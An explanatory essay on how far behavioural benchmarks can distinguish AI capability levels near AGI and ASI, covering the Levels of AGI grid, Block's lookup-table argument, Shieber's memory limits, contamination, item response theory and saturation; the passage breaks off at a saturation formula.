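# Can behavioural benchmarks separate AI capability levels near general intelligence?

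## Capability levels and what it means for a test to separate them

Artificial intelligence researchers track progress mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A *behavioural benchmark* scores only a system's outputs, without examining its internal workings. A typical example is GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions. A system's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly, which can be compared with the score of human experts on the same questions (a *human baseline*). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists a score of 87.7% for OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024, which was above the expert baseline.

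A *structural measure* comes from a system's architecture, weights, internal activity or training. For example, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, name five architectural features that they think genuine intelligence requires, including the fusion of several senses and a layer that coordinates specialised parts. They grade systems on a five-level scale by how fully these features are in place. Among other things, an assessor must check whether the system can revise a single body of knowledge without retraining. They also distinguish human-like intelligence, which means thinking in the way humans do, from human-level intelligence, which means thinking as well as humans do. A system can have either without the other, and behavioural benchmarks bear on human-level intelligence.

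Benchmark scores are hardest to interpret in the range from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to artificial superintelligence (ASI). AGI is, roughly, a system as capable as a typical person across most mental work, and ASI is a system far beyond that. Both are *capability levels*, or named bands of ability. A test *separates* two systems if it shows, beyond measurement error, that they differ in ability or lie on different sides of a level boundary.

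### The Levels of AGI grid

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, sets out the best-known set of levels, the "Levels of AGI". It sorts systems by *performance*, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and *generality*, which is how wide a range of tasks it does that well. The grid below combines the two and includes some of the paper's examples from 2023.

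| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk (people do the work) |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Imagen | none yet |
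| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | the game players Deep Blue and AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none yet (this cell is ASI) |

The percentiles rank a system among adults who already have the skill in question. For example, a system's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English, rather than everyone's. Level 1 is the exception, because it compares the system with an unskilled person.

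A general system reaches a level by meeting its threshold on *most* cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. Language models of September 2023, for example, wrote short essays and simple code at Level 2, but Morris and colleagues rated them Level 1 overall because they performed no higher than Level 1 on most tasks, including mathematics.

"Levels of AGI" proposes no benchmark and does not fix the share of tasks that counts as "most", though it suggests that the share would be very high and probably below 100%. It does explain why showing that a system has not reached a level is easier than showing that it has. A tester can rule out a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Confirming a level takes a broad suite to which testers keep adding new tasks, after which they can assume that any undiscovered failures are too odd to matter in practice.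 The method for ruling out a level is slightly at odds with the definition, because a system that has to pass only most tasks can fail a handful and still qualify.

The grid also divides generality much more coarsely than performance. It has six rows for performance but only two columns for generality, "narrow" and "general", so a system that is competent at a third of human mental work has no obvious place. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses the same percentiles but defines graded levels of generality for AI agents.

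The grid puts every general system that beats all humans in the same top cell, whether by a narrow or an enormous margin. Its levels therefore cannot distinguish one superhuman general system from another.

### A higher bar for superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from DeepMind, keeps the second level of the grid and raises the last one. It defines AGI as a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which it equates with "Competent AGI". Its ASI has to beat organised groups, whereas Level 5 requires only that a system beat every individual. The paper's example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and culture of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better than such a group on virtually any task, perhaps ten times faster or more.

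The cut-off date fixes which tools the human experts can use. Without it, the comparison would drift as tools improved, and the experts could even build an ASI first and let it solve the problem. The authors considered another definition, on which a system counts as an ASI once adding a large group of humans to it makes no difference to the result, but set it aside partly because it puts the bar higher still. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence more loosely, as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", with no group of experts and no deadline.

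The ten-year trial is useful because it puts a wide gap between AGI and ASI, though nobody can run it and Genewein and colleagues do not suggest that anyone should. A system at the human median and a system that outdoes an entire research field differ so much that even a crude test should tell them apart, provided that the tasks are hard enough for the better system to show its advantage. The trial is less help in distinguishing systems within the gap. A system at expert level on a broad set of tasks would fall between AGI and ASI, where Genewein and colleagues deliberately draw no finer lines.

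### A score without steps

They leave the boundaries loose because no boundary stands out on a formal measure of intelligence. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expresses each part of it mathematically.

An agent, written $\pi$, is anything that chooses actions in the light of what has happened so far. An environment, $\mu$, answers each action with an observation and a reward. Almost any game or exam fits this mould. In one of their examples the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses the number of heads, and a correct guess earns money. If the coins turn out to have a bias, a good agent notices and changes its guesses. The expected total reward of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ is $V_\mu^\pi$, and Legg and Hutter admit only environments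 in which the total can never exceed 1. The agent's score is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where $E$ is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate, chance events included. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. In words, take every computable environment, work out how much reward the agent can expect there, multiply by a weight that shrinks as the environment becomes more complex, and add everything up. Each extra bit of description halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit description counts for 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description for about a millionth. The weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts.

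The sum favours agents that do well in many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue earns a very high reward in chess, but chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little in other environments. Legg and Hutter place it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has earned reward after which observation. The theoretical agent AIXI considers every computable environment it could be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward, so by construction no agent scores higher.

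The scale has no gaps between a random agent and AIXI. If agent A scores $a$ and agent B scores $b$, a third agent can toss a biased coin once, at the start, and then behave like A with probability $p$ and like B otherwise. Its score is $pa + (1-p)b$, so varying $p$ gives every score between $a$ and $b$. Humans are somewhere on this scale too, but they are not part of the formula. Legg and Hutter found it hard to guess where humans would fall, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses and might perform poorly in complex abstract environments. Anyone who wants a boundary at "median human" has to define it separately and then measure where it lies on the scale.

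That measurement is impossible in the strict sense, because nobody can compute the score. Establishing $K(\mu)$ requires knowing that no shorter program does the same job, which means running all the shorter programs to see what they produce. Some of them never stop, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that have not finished yet. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the difficulty to this problem, known as the halting problem. A tester can find shorter descriptions of an environment but cannot, in general, prove that any of them is the shortest. The sum also has infinitely many terms, while a tester has time for only a finite sample. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the measure as a theoretical definition, unsuited to evaluating real agents directly, and looks for an estimate.

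The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, which is set by the *reference machine* that runs the program. Changing the machine can alter each environment's weight only by a bounded factor, but that factor may differ between environments, so the change can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines, but admitted that they had no elegant way to remove it.

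### Three jobs for a test

Real benchmarks are much humbler than this, and people ask them to do three quite different things.

The least demanding way to separate two systems is to *rank* them. Both attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, and the tester checks whether the difference in scores is larger than the noise, which can be considerable. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) warns that a generative system may give wildly different results when it repeats a single complex task. But ranking needs no human participants and no theory of what intelligence is.

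A test may also have to *place* a system on a human scale, which requires testing people. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions and tools as the system. The system's score is the percentage of the sample it outperforms. This score depends heavily on who is in the sample. A program that translates Japanese contracts about as well as a second-year language student would beat nearly everyone in a sample of the general public but hardly any professional translators, so the same translations could put it near the 99th percentile or near the bottom.

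The most ambitious job is to *decide* whether a system has crossed a named boundary, such as the one for AGI. This requires everything that placing does, plus a list of tasks, a threshold and a rule for combining the results. Public definitions rarely supply these. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares three company definitions: OpenAI's refers to "most economically valuable work", Google's to "most cognitive tasks", and Microsoft's to "all tasks". None of them specifies whether the system should be compared with the best available human, a random one or an average one.

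Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test a claim against six positions on what AGI means. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a ladder of capability levels, psychometric profiles or the efficiency of learning. The economic definitions gave no answer without data on how many workers had been replaced, and the sixth position rejected the yes-or-no question. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exact tally deserves little trust, but it is hard to see how any benchmark result could have brought the six into agreement. Helen Toner, who has collected a list of such definitions, concludes that AGI was always "a fuzzy cloud" and not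 a specific milestone.

### Uneven ability profiles

Even with one definition and perfectly accurate scores, a test can do the first job and fail at the third, because a system's abilities can be uneven. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call current models "jagged" because they reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at some tasks that most people find simple. The table below gives invented percentiles for three systems, measured against skilled adults.

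| Ability | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90 | 99 | 60 |
| Programming | 85 | 99 | 60 |
| Factual knowledge | 95 | 99 | 60 |
| Reading | 70 | 90 | 60 |
| Planning over several weeks | 20 | 45 | 60 |
| Learning and keeping a new skill | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| *Average* | *62* | *77* | *60* |

B is ahead of A in every row, so it ranks higher whatever weights a tester gives the six abilities. Whether B is an AGI, in the sense of reaching the 50th percentile on most tasks, depends on what "most" means and how the tester divides abilities into tasks. If "most" means more than half, B qualifies with four abilities out of six. It reaches the 90th percentile on the same four, so it would also be an Expert AGI, despite planning worse than the median adult. If "most" means nine tasks in ten, B is not even Competent. And if the tester treats planning and learning as broad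 fields and splits each into three tasks, on which B does just as poorly as before, B passes four tasks out of ten and misses a simple majority as well.

System C, by contrast, is unremarkable at everything and has the lowest average of the three, yet it qualifies as a Competent AGI under every one of these rules. Its rank depends on the tester's priorities, since C comes first if planning and learning matter most and last if mathematics does. Testers can dispute any ranking in this way unless one system leads in all or nearly all abilities.

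Burnell and colleagues would side with C. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and treat a score below the human median in even one of them as a sign of significant weakness. They argue that real tasks draw on several faculties together, so a system that cannot plan will probably struggle with any long piece of work, however much it knows. They concede that researchers still have to demonstrate these links between single faculties and practical performance. Their rule is clearer than "most tasks", but it makes the verdict depend on the weakest score and its margin of error. If B's 45 for planning could be off by ten points either way, the tester cannot tell whether B is above or below the median.

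Actual systems look more like B than like C. Genewein and colleagues report that recent AI has produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, but that it is still weak at learning on the job, handling very long contexts and planning robustly. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because its strong abilities will have passed the human level long before its weak ones reach it. If they are right, the tests that help show whether a system has reached AGI are the ones on which AI still does badly, and further records in mathematics or programming would not make a system an AGI.

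Above the human range, percentiles don't measure how much better a system is than people. B's three scores of 99 could belong to a system slightly better than almost all specialists or to one far better than any of them, and two systems that both beat every person in the sample get the same percentile. Of the three jobs, only ranking the two systems directly can still separate them, and it works only if the tasks are hard enough to avoid saturation, where both systems score near the maximum.

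## Arguments about what behaviour alone can establish

A benchmark score records behaviour, and any claim about a system's capability level goes beyond that record. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how far behaviour can support such claims. Most of the debate concerns the Turing Test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

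### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argues that no conversational test could be enough to establish intelligence. He first strengthens the test by removing the human judge, because human judges are unreliable. ELIZA, a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords, fooled people so well that its author's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block therefore considers defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Because this definition requires only the capacity, it includes people who could reply sensibly but are paralysed or choose to act stupid.

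His case against this definition runs as follows.

1. A person can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour, so the set of all possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous.
2. A team with unlimited time and money could list every conversation in which one party's replies all make sense. Block suggests that the team write the replies his Aunt Bertha might give.
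3. A very simple machine could store the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each further remark it looks for a conversation that matches everything so far.
4. This machine can reply sensibly to anything a judge types within the hour, so it meets the definition.
5. The machine is not intelligent. It plays back lines that its programmers thought of, and Block credits it with "the intelligence of a toaster".
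6. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on the processing behind the replies.

The argument does not depend on the one-hour limit or on typing. The team could prepare a longer list for a longer test. Block also thinks a similar list could control a robot that acted like a person in every situation, because sense organs can register only finitely many distinguishable inputs in a given time.

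Block supports his claim that the machine has no intelligence of its own with the story of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant himself. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, rejects his conclusion and locates the machine's failing in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes.

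Block doesn't require a system to think as humans do to be intelligent. He imagines Martians who behave like us and write for our journals but have very different psychological mechanisms, and he says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out only one kind of processing. A language model that reaches its answers in an inhuman way is in the same position as the Martians unless someone can show that its processing is as empty as the lookup table's.

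One objection is that nobody could build the table. Block himself estimates that an hour's conversation might run to 100 sentences, each with about $10^{15}$ meaningful possibilities. That gives $10^{1500}$ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and that a single conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim whether or not physics permits it. This is a fair defence of his argument about definitions, but physical limits matter a great deal to someone testing a real machine.

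### How long a memorising machine could last

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and that passing the test therefore does not logically prove intelligence. He settles for a slightly weaker proof, which has a tiny, known chance of error and applies only to machines that could exist in this universe. To make it work, he has to show that a sample of conversations can reveal a general capacity, and that a system with this capacity cannot be relying on memorised replies.

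The sampling uses ordinary statistics. Suppose a system counts as having the general capacity if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. A tester draws $k$ sequences at random and passes the system if it responds sensibly to more than three quarters of them. A system without the capacity could pass by luck, but the probability is less than $e^{-k/16}$. That bound is about 1 in 500 with 100 sequences and about 1 in $10^{27}$ with 1,000. The two thresholds are arbitrary, and moving them only changes how many sequences the tester needs.

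Memorising then runs into a problem of size. If the judge's remarks carry $n$ bits of information, there are about $2^n$ different sequences of them, and a table needs an entry for a good share of these. Each extra bit doubles the table. A store that holds $S$ bits is therefore full once the test is longer than about

$$n = \log_2 S$$

Shieber deliberately exaggerates how large $S$ could be. He assumes that a machine could keep one bit in every Planck volume, a region about $10^{-35}$ metres across, below which an attempt to store anything would create a black hole. That gives $10^{105}$ bits per cubic metre. The part of the universe that could ever have affected a given place is smaller than $10^{79}$ cubic metres, so the total is at most $10^{184}$ bits, which he rounds up to $10^{200}$. The logarithm of this huge number is small:

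$$\log_2 10^{200} \approx 664 \text{ bits}$$

English carries about one bit per character, or five per word, so 664 bits is about 133 words. At 200 words a minute, the machine runs out after about 40 seconds. If Shieber had underestimated the capacity of the universe by a thousand orders of magnitude, the machine would still last only about 800 words, or four minutes.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, refined the estimate. For a store of radius $r$ and information density $\alpha$, with speech arriving at $\beta = 16.7$ bits per second, the longest test is

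$$t = \frac{\log_2(\alpha r^3)}{\beta}$$

He also accounted for the time signals take to cross the memory. A memory as large as the universe would be useless in conversation, because a reply from its far edge would take billions of years to arrive.

| Memory store | Bits stored | Longest test |
|---|---|---|
| The universe, ignoring signal delays | one per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| A universe ten times older, ignoring signal delays | one per Planck volume | 37.2 seconds |
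| Largest store that allows one signal to go out and back during the test | one per Planck volume | 26.9 seconds |
| A store the size of the Earth | one per Planck volume | 25.2 seconds |
| A store one mile in radius | one per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
| A store one mile in radius | a trillion per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The times barely change because they depend on the logarithm of the storage. Making the universe ten times wider multiplies the storage by a thousand, which adds only ten bits, or 0.6 seconds, to the test. Physicists had already proposed stricter limits, which depend on a region's surface area instead of its volume. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, cites one such upper bound of about $10^{120}$ bits, and his later calculation reduces the longest test to 18 seconds. By the same formula, an exabyte (a million terabytes)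 of storage corresponds to a test of less than four seconds, or about a dozen words.

These figures slightly underestimate how long a conversation the machine could handle. A table with one prepared reply to each remark grows only with what the judge says, so a conversation in which both sides talk equally could last about twice as long. Doubling the length makes little difference. In a blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber concludes that a test short enough for the machine to pass is "no Turing Test at all".

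Block had anticipated part of this reply. He says that requiring a system to avoid an exponentially growing store imposes a condition on its inner workings, which concedes his point. Shieber answers that behaviour, together with some very safe assumptions about physics, can establish that the system meets the condition. Shieber has the stronger argument on this narrow question, because a long, unpredictable conversation does reveal something about the inside of the machine.

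Shieber's calculation rules out only the possibility that the machine is a giant table. He says that he has defeated one objection and has not shown that passing the test guarantees intelligence. Block also describes a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the path of every particle in their body. This computer solves the same equations repeatedly, so its memory need not grow with the conversation, and Shieber's calculation doesn't apply to it. It is much less clear that this computer would lack intelligence than that the table would. Shieber reports that Block later thought he had gone too far in a similar claim about a robot that simulates a person's psychology.

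The calculation also gives a benchmark much less protection than it gives a conversation. It works because the judge can ask anything without warning. A benchmark is a fixed list, and the answer key to 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each fits into 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. Shieber points out that a demonstration proves nothing if the judge keeps to topics the machine was prepared for, yet an outsider cannot tell its transcript from that of an honest test. A machine can also do as well as a person by secretly passing its questions to one, as in Jones's chess trick. A convincing test therefore needs fresh, wide-ranging questions and control over whom or what the system can consult.

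### A table compiled from a mind

Shieber does not dispute the claim that the table, if it existed, would be unintelligent, but the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) does in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*.

McDermott first insists that the lookup table be complete. He sees no sign that a smaller machine with some stored conversations and ELIZA-like tricks could do as well as most people, as Block had suggested it might. He lets the judge type up to 500 characters per turn, mostly words from a list of 10,000, and finds about $10^{367}$ possible inputs for a single turn. Over fifty turns, the table grows to well over $10^{17{,}000}$ entries. Shrinking it to a practical size would mean dealing with grammar, meaning and the flow of topics, which would be AI research.

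McDermott then asks who writes the replies. If an actor at the other end of the line played Aunt Bertha, the judge would clearly be talking to the actor. If $10^{367}$ actors each recorded a reply to a different possible opening remark, and the judge heard the recording that fit, the judge would still be talking to actors, with a short delay. The actors could work two turns ahead, then three, and eventually a whole hour ahead, which would produce Block's table. He finds no delay long enough to make a relay of other people's thoughts an independent contestant, so he rules out any table that people wrote.

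A program could produce the table instead. McDermott supposes that a program models Aunt Bertha's mind, except perhaps her conscious experience, and is as intelligent as she is. (Someone who thinks no program could be intelligent doesn't need Block's table.) He then rewrites the program in steps like those a compiler uses to speed up code.

1. Replace the instruction to read a remark and react to it with a separate branch for every remark the judge could type.
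2. In each branch the remark is now fixed, so work out the reply in advance and store it, drawing any random numbers beforehand.
3. Do the same for the next turn in every branch, and continue until the hour is used up.
4. Flatten the branches into one long list and throw away the program's memory of the conversation, which no longer has any work to do.

The result is the table. The behaviour is the same at every stage, and McDermott finds no plausible step at which the intelligence disappears. He concludes that nobody can simply assume the table lacks intelligence.

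The absence of a sharp line is weak evidence, since one can also remove a heap of sand grain by grain without finding the grain that ends the heap. McDermott's own point about actors also seems to weaken his argument. To work out the replies in advance, the compiler has to run the program's reasoning on every possible remark, so the finished table seems to relay the program's thoughts after a delay. Some of the rewriting steps he calls mindless consist of running a program that he takes to have a mind.

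His construction does matter to a tester, because the table behaves exactly like the original program throughout the hour-long test but, unlike the program, cannot continue after it.

### Tiers of performance

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks apply the behavioural approach to actual systems and argue that the best language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence. Subasioglu and Subasioglu summarise the case as resting on increasingly demanding tiers of performance rather than on any single test. Chen and colleagues concede that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities arose, but hold that performance should decide whether the models are generally intelligent.

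A cascade is more convincing than a single test if a system can fail each tier independently, so how much the tiers differ matters more than how many there are. Suppose a system without general ability has an even chance of passing each of five tiers. If those chances are independent, it has a 1 in 32 chance of passing all five. But if one flaw, such as training on very similar questions, would let it pass every tier, then passing all five is little more evidence of general ability than passing one.

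Subasioglu and Subasioglu object that a cascade depends on the quality of its tests. They cite research disputing that well-known benchmarks measure the general abilities named in their titles, and add that the tiers do not all measure one fixed property. Chen and colleagues have a reasonable answer to the objection about the tiers, because if general intelligence is competence across many different tasks, the tests should measure different things. The objection about benchmark validity is more serious, and it applies to each tier separately.

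Some of Subasioglu and Subasioglu's evidence is out of date. They cite scores in the low single digits on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to resist memorisation, but later models have scored much higher. They also argue that a field that cannot explain its systems' abilities has no principled basis for planning its research. If so, that is a good reason to study mechanisms, but it doesn't show that the systems lack general intelligence.

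A published reply to the comment argues instead that humans and designed models are not comparable black boxes. The objection has some force. When a stranger passes a medical exam, an employer can safely assume a great deal that the exam never tested, such as the ability to remember a patient from one day to the next, because people are similar enough to one another. A model that passes the same exam may have no such memory. Its developers also chose its training material, possibly with the exam in mind.

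This weakens the inference from the tasks on the exam to other tasks, but it doesn't make the model's answers less correct. Testers can partly solve the problem by testing those other tasks directly. An unfamiliar mechanism is also not necessarily an inferior one, as Block's Martians show. Even if Chen and colleagues are right that today's models have crossed the boundary of general intelligence, their conclusion doesn't measure how far past it the models are.

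### Capacity and exposure

Subasioglu and Subasioglu put more weight on another argument. Psychologists who measure intelligence distinguish what people know from their capacity to acquire and use knowledge. An intelligent adult can fail an exam in a subject they have never studied. Subasioglu and Subasioglu argue that a benchmark score mixes the two. A system may fail because it lacks the capacity or because its training never covered the material, and it may succeed only because its training did. Test questions have turned up in training data, and outsiders can't correct scores for this because the data are neither public nor fixed.

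A simple model shows how bad this can be. Suppose a system has memorised the answers to a fraction $m$ of the questions and gets a fraction $c$ of the others right by its own efforts. Its score is

$$\text{score} = m + (1 - m)\,c$$

A score of 80% could come from a system that memorised none of the answers and solved 80% of the questions, one that memorised half and solved 60% of the rest, or one that memorised three quarters and solved 20% of the rest. Nobody can distinguish these systems by their score alone, though on new questions they would get 80%, 60% and 20%.

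Subasioglu and Subasioglu regard the mixture as inherent in any test of what a system can currently do, so that better benchmarks could not remove it. That is too strong for memorised answers. If a tester writes new questions after training ends and keeps them private, and the questions are not close copies of old ones, $m$ is zero and the score is $c$. Open research problems are an even clearer case. When one of the mathematical manuscripts that Genewein and colleagues describe settles an open question, the system cannot have found the solution in its training data, because no solution existed.

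A weaker form of the argument still holds, because $c$ itself depends on exposure. A system that has read most of published mathematics brings more methods and examples to a new problem than any mathematician could, and its success may be due as much to these as to its skill in using them. Failure is also still ambiguous. A system that cannot read the shorthand one warehouse uses for its stock may be unable to learn it, or may never have had the chance. The tester can find out which only by teaching the system the shorthand and seeing how much instruction it needs.

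Success on unseen tasks is good evidence of an ability that goes beyond recall, but it doesn't show how well that ability would carry over to a field people have written little about. Human scores also reflect both capacity and exposure, and the percentiles in "Levels of AGI" compare systems with adults who have already learned the skill. A hospital that needs someone to read X-rays can use a score that combines the two, but the combination is a problem when a tester uses the score to predict performance in another field.

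### Performance or structure

What a benchmark can establish about a system's level depends on how levels are defined. "Levels of AGI" defines its levels by performance, and Genewein and colleagues define AGI and ASI the same way. Under such a definition, any system that does everything a Competent AGI has to do is a Competent AGI, however it works internally. A structural measure can then only be evidence about untested performance. Such evidence can be valuable, because it can predict failures that testing has not revealed. For example, someone who knew that a chatbot worked from a lookup table covering one hour of conversation would predict that it would fail in the sixty-first minute, even if the first sixty were flawless.

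Subasioglu and Subasioglu define levels by structure, grading systems on five architectural features. Under such a definition, two systems could answer every question identically and still be at different levels, so no benchmark can establish a system's level. Scores can still help rule out some architectures, as Shieber's calculation shows for giant tables, but many others could produce the same results. Researchers who define levels by structure can therefore agree with those who define them by performance about every score and still disagree about a system's level.

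Behaviour is therefore the right kind of evidence for comparing AGI and ASI as Genewein and colleagues define them. The difficulty is that a test can sample so little of it. Block's argument doesn't change this, because it concerns a different question. He says explicitly that by intelligence he means the possession of thought or reason, not the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Someone could accept that Block's table has no thoughts and still rank its conversation above ELIZA's.

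In principle, the table could have any degree of ability. McDermott points out that some possible table settles every mathematical conjecture of interest to humanity. But such a table could arise only by a miracle or from a program that could already do the mathematics. A table that people write contains only what people can work out, though it could still seem superhuman for a while. Block imagines a man with a photographic memory and no other gifts who holds a brilliant philosophical conversation by reciting lines that a team of philosophers wrote for him. A team with years to prepare could make its machine quicker and wittier than any of its members.

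The team could not give the machine a correct proof of something that nobody had managed to prove. In this respect, at least, superhuman ability is harder to fake than human ability, because a tester can set tasks whose answers nobody knows beforehand but which can be checked afterwards. Such tasks are safer from memorisation than the exam questions that benchmarks use to compare systems with ordinary people.

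## Why benchmarks stop telling the best models apart

The simplest use of a benchmark is to rank two systems, but even ranking fails once both answer almost every question correctly. Item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams, shows how quickly a test loses its ability to rank systems and how much adding harder questions can help.

### What one question reveals

The theory gives each test-taker an ability, $\theta$, and each question, or *item*, a difficulty, $b$, on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer is

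$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is one half. The item's *discrimination*, $a$, sets how steeply the probability rises around that point. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fits this curve to language models' answers, along with a simpler version without $a$ and another that allows for lucky guesses. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, uses a similar curve.

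The amount a single item reveals about ability is its *information*:

$$I = a^2P(1-P)$$

With $a = 1$, a question's information peaks at 0.25 when the chance of success is one half, and it shrinks towards zero as success or failure becomes certain. Questions that every system gets right, or that every system gets wrong, therefore don't help rank the systems. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) shows the same peak in HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion, where the most informative questions are those whose difficulty is close to the model's ability. Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total.

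Consider a test of 200 items that all have $a = 1$ and $b = 0$.

| Ability $\theta$ | Chance of success per item | Expected correct answers | Information per item | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 100.0 | 0.250 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 176.2 | 0.105 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 190.5 | 0.045 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 198.7 | 0.007 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 199.8 | 0.001 | 2.34 |

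To compare two systems, a tester divides the expected gap between their scores by the standard error of that gap:

$$z = \frac{P_2-P_1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{P_1(1-P_1)+P_2(1-P_2)}{200}}}$$

A two-unit gap in ability always multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 7.4, but the expected gap in score shrinks as both systems improve. Systems at 0 and 2 differ by 76 questions, which gives a $z$ of 9.0. Systems at 3 and 5 differ by eight questions, with a $z$ of 2.5. Systems at 5 and 7 differ by about one question, and their $z$ of 0.9 is below the usual minimum of about 2 for calling a difference real. The tester would need roughly 870 items of this difficulty to separate the last pair at the usual 95% level, and about 18,500 to separate them as clearly as the first pair.

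Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, so they lose information more gradually. Their items also differ in discrimination, which is how well an item separates stronger models from weaker ones. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), discrimination varied by a factor of about ten within each of the eight benchmarks. A hard item doesn't necessarily discriminate well. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that the mathematics subjects in MMLU, a broad exam of school and university knowledge, were relatively difficult but separated the models less well than high school psychology did.

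### When the answer key is wrong

Now suppose that 3% of the answer keys are wrong, which is six items on the 200-item test. That rate is realistic for older tests. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on an Arabic-centric language model, cites an estimated average of at least 3.3% across ten standard test sets. If the grader marks every correct answer to those six items as wrong, a system that answers all 200 items correctly scores 194, or 97%. The expected score is now 96.4% for the system at ability 5 and 96.9% for the one at ability 7. Both appear to have more than three points left to gain, but greater ability cannot raise either score above 97%.

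If the tester doesn't know about the six items and applies the same formula to the lower scores, the three $z$-scores become 8.5, 1.7 and 0.3, and the middle pair no longer passes the usual threshold. If the tester finds and deletes the six items, the $z$-scores return to 8.9, 2.5 and 0.9, close to their original values.

The damage is worse if the weaker system sometimes gives the wrong answer listed in the key, because it makes the same mistake as the question's author or has memorised the key. If it matches two of the six incorrect keys, its expected score is 194.7 points, against 193.8 for the stronger system, and the ranking reverses. A longer test with the same share of incorrect keys would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

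### Saturation and stagnation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark *saturated* if the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has *stagnated*. For example, five models might all score around 40% on an engineering exam because none of them can read circuit diagrams. A sixth that can read them would score higher, and the exam would tell models apart again. A saturated exam has no comparable set of questions left for a better model to get right.

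This definition does not depend on human performance. Human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and models can still differ after they have passed one. If chemists average 60% on a test, models that score 70%, 80% and 90% are all above the human level, but the test can still easily tell them apart if it has enough questions. It stops being informative when the models' ability is far above the difficulty of its questions, regardless of how well the chemists do.

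To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the best score on a leaderboard, $s_1$, and the fifth best, $s_5$, both as fractions. They estimate the standard error of the gap and divide the gap by it:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}$$

The saturation index is then

$$S = e^{-R^2}$$

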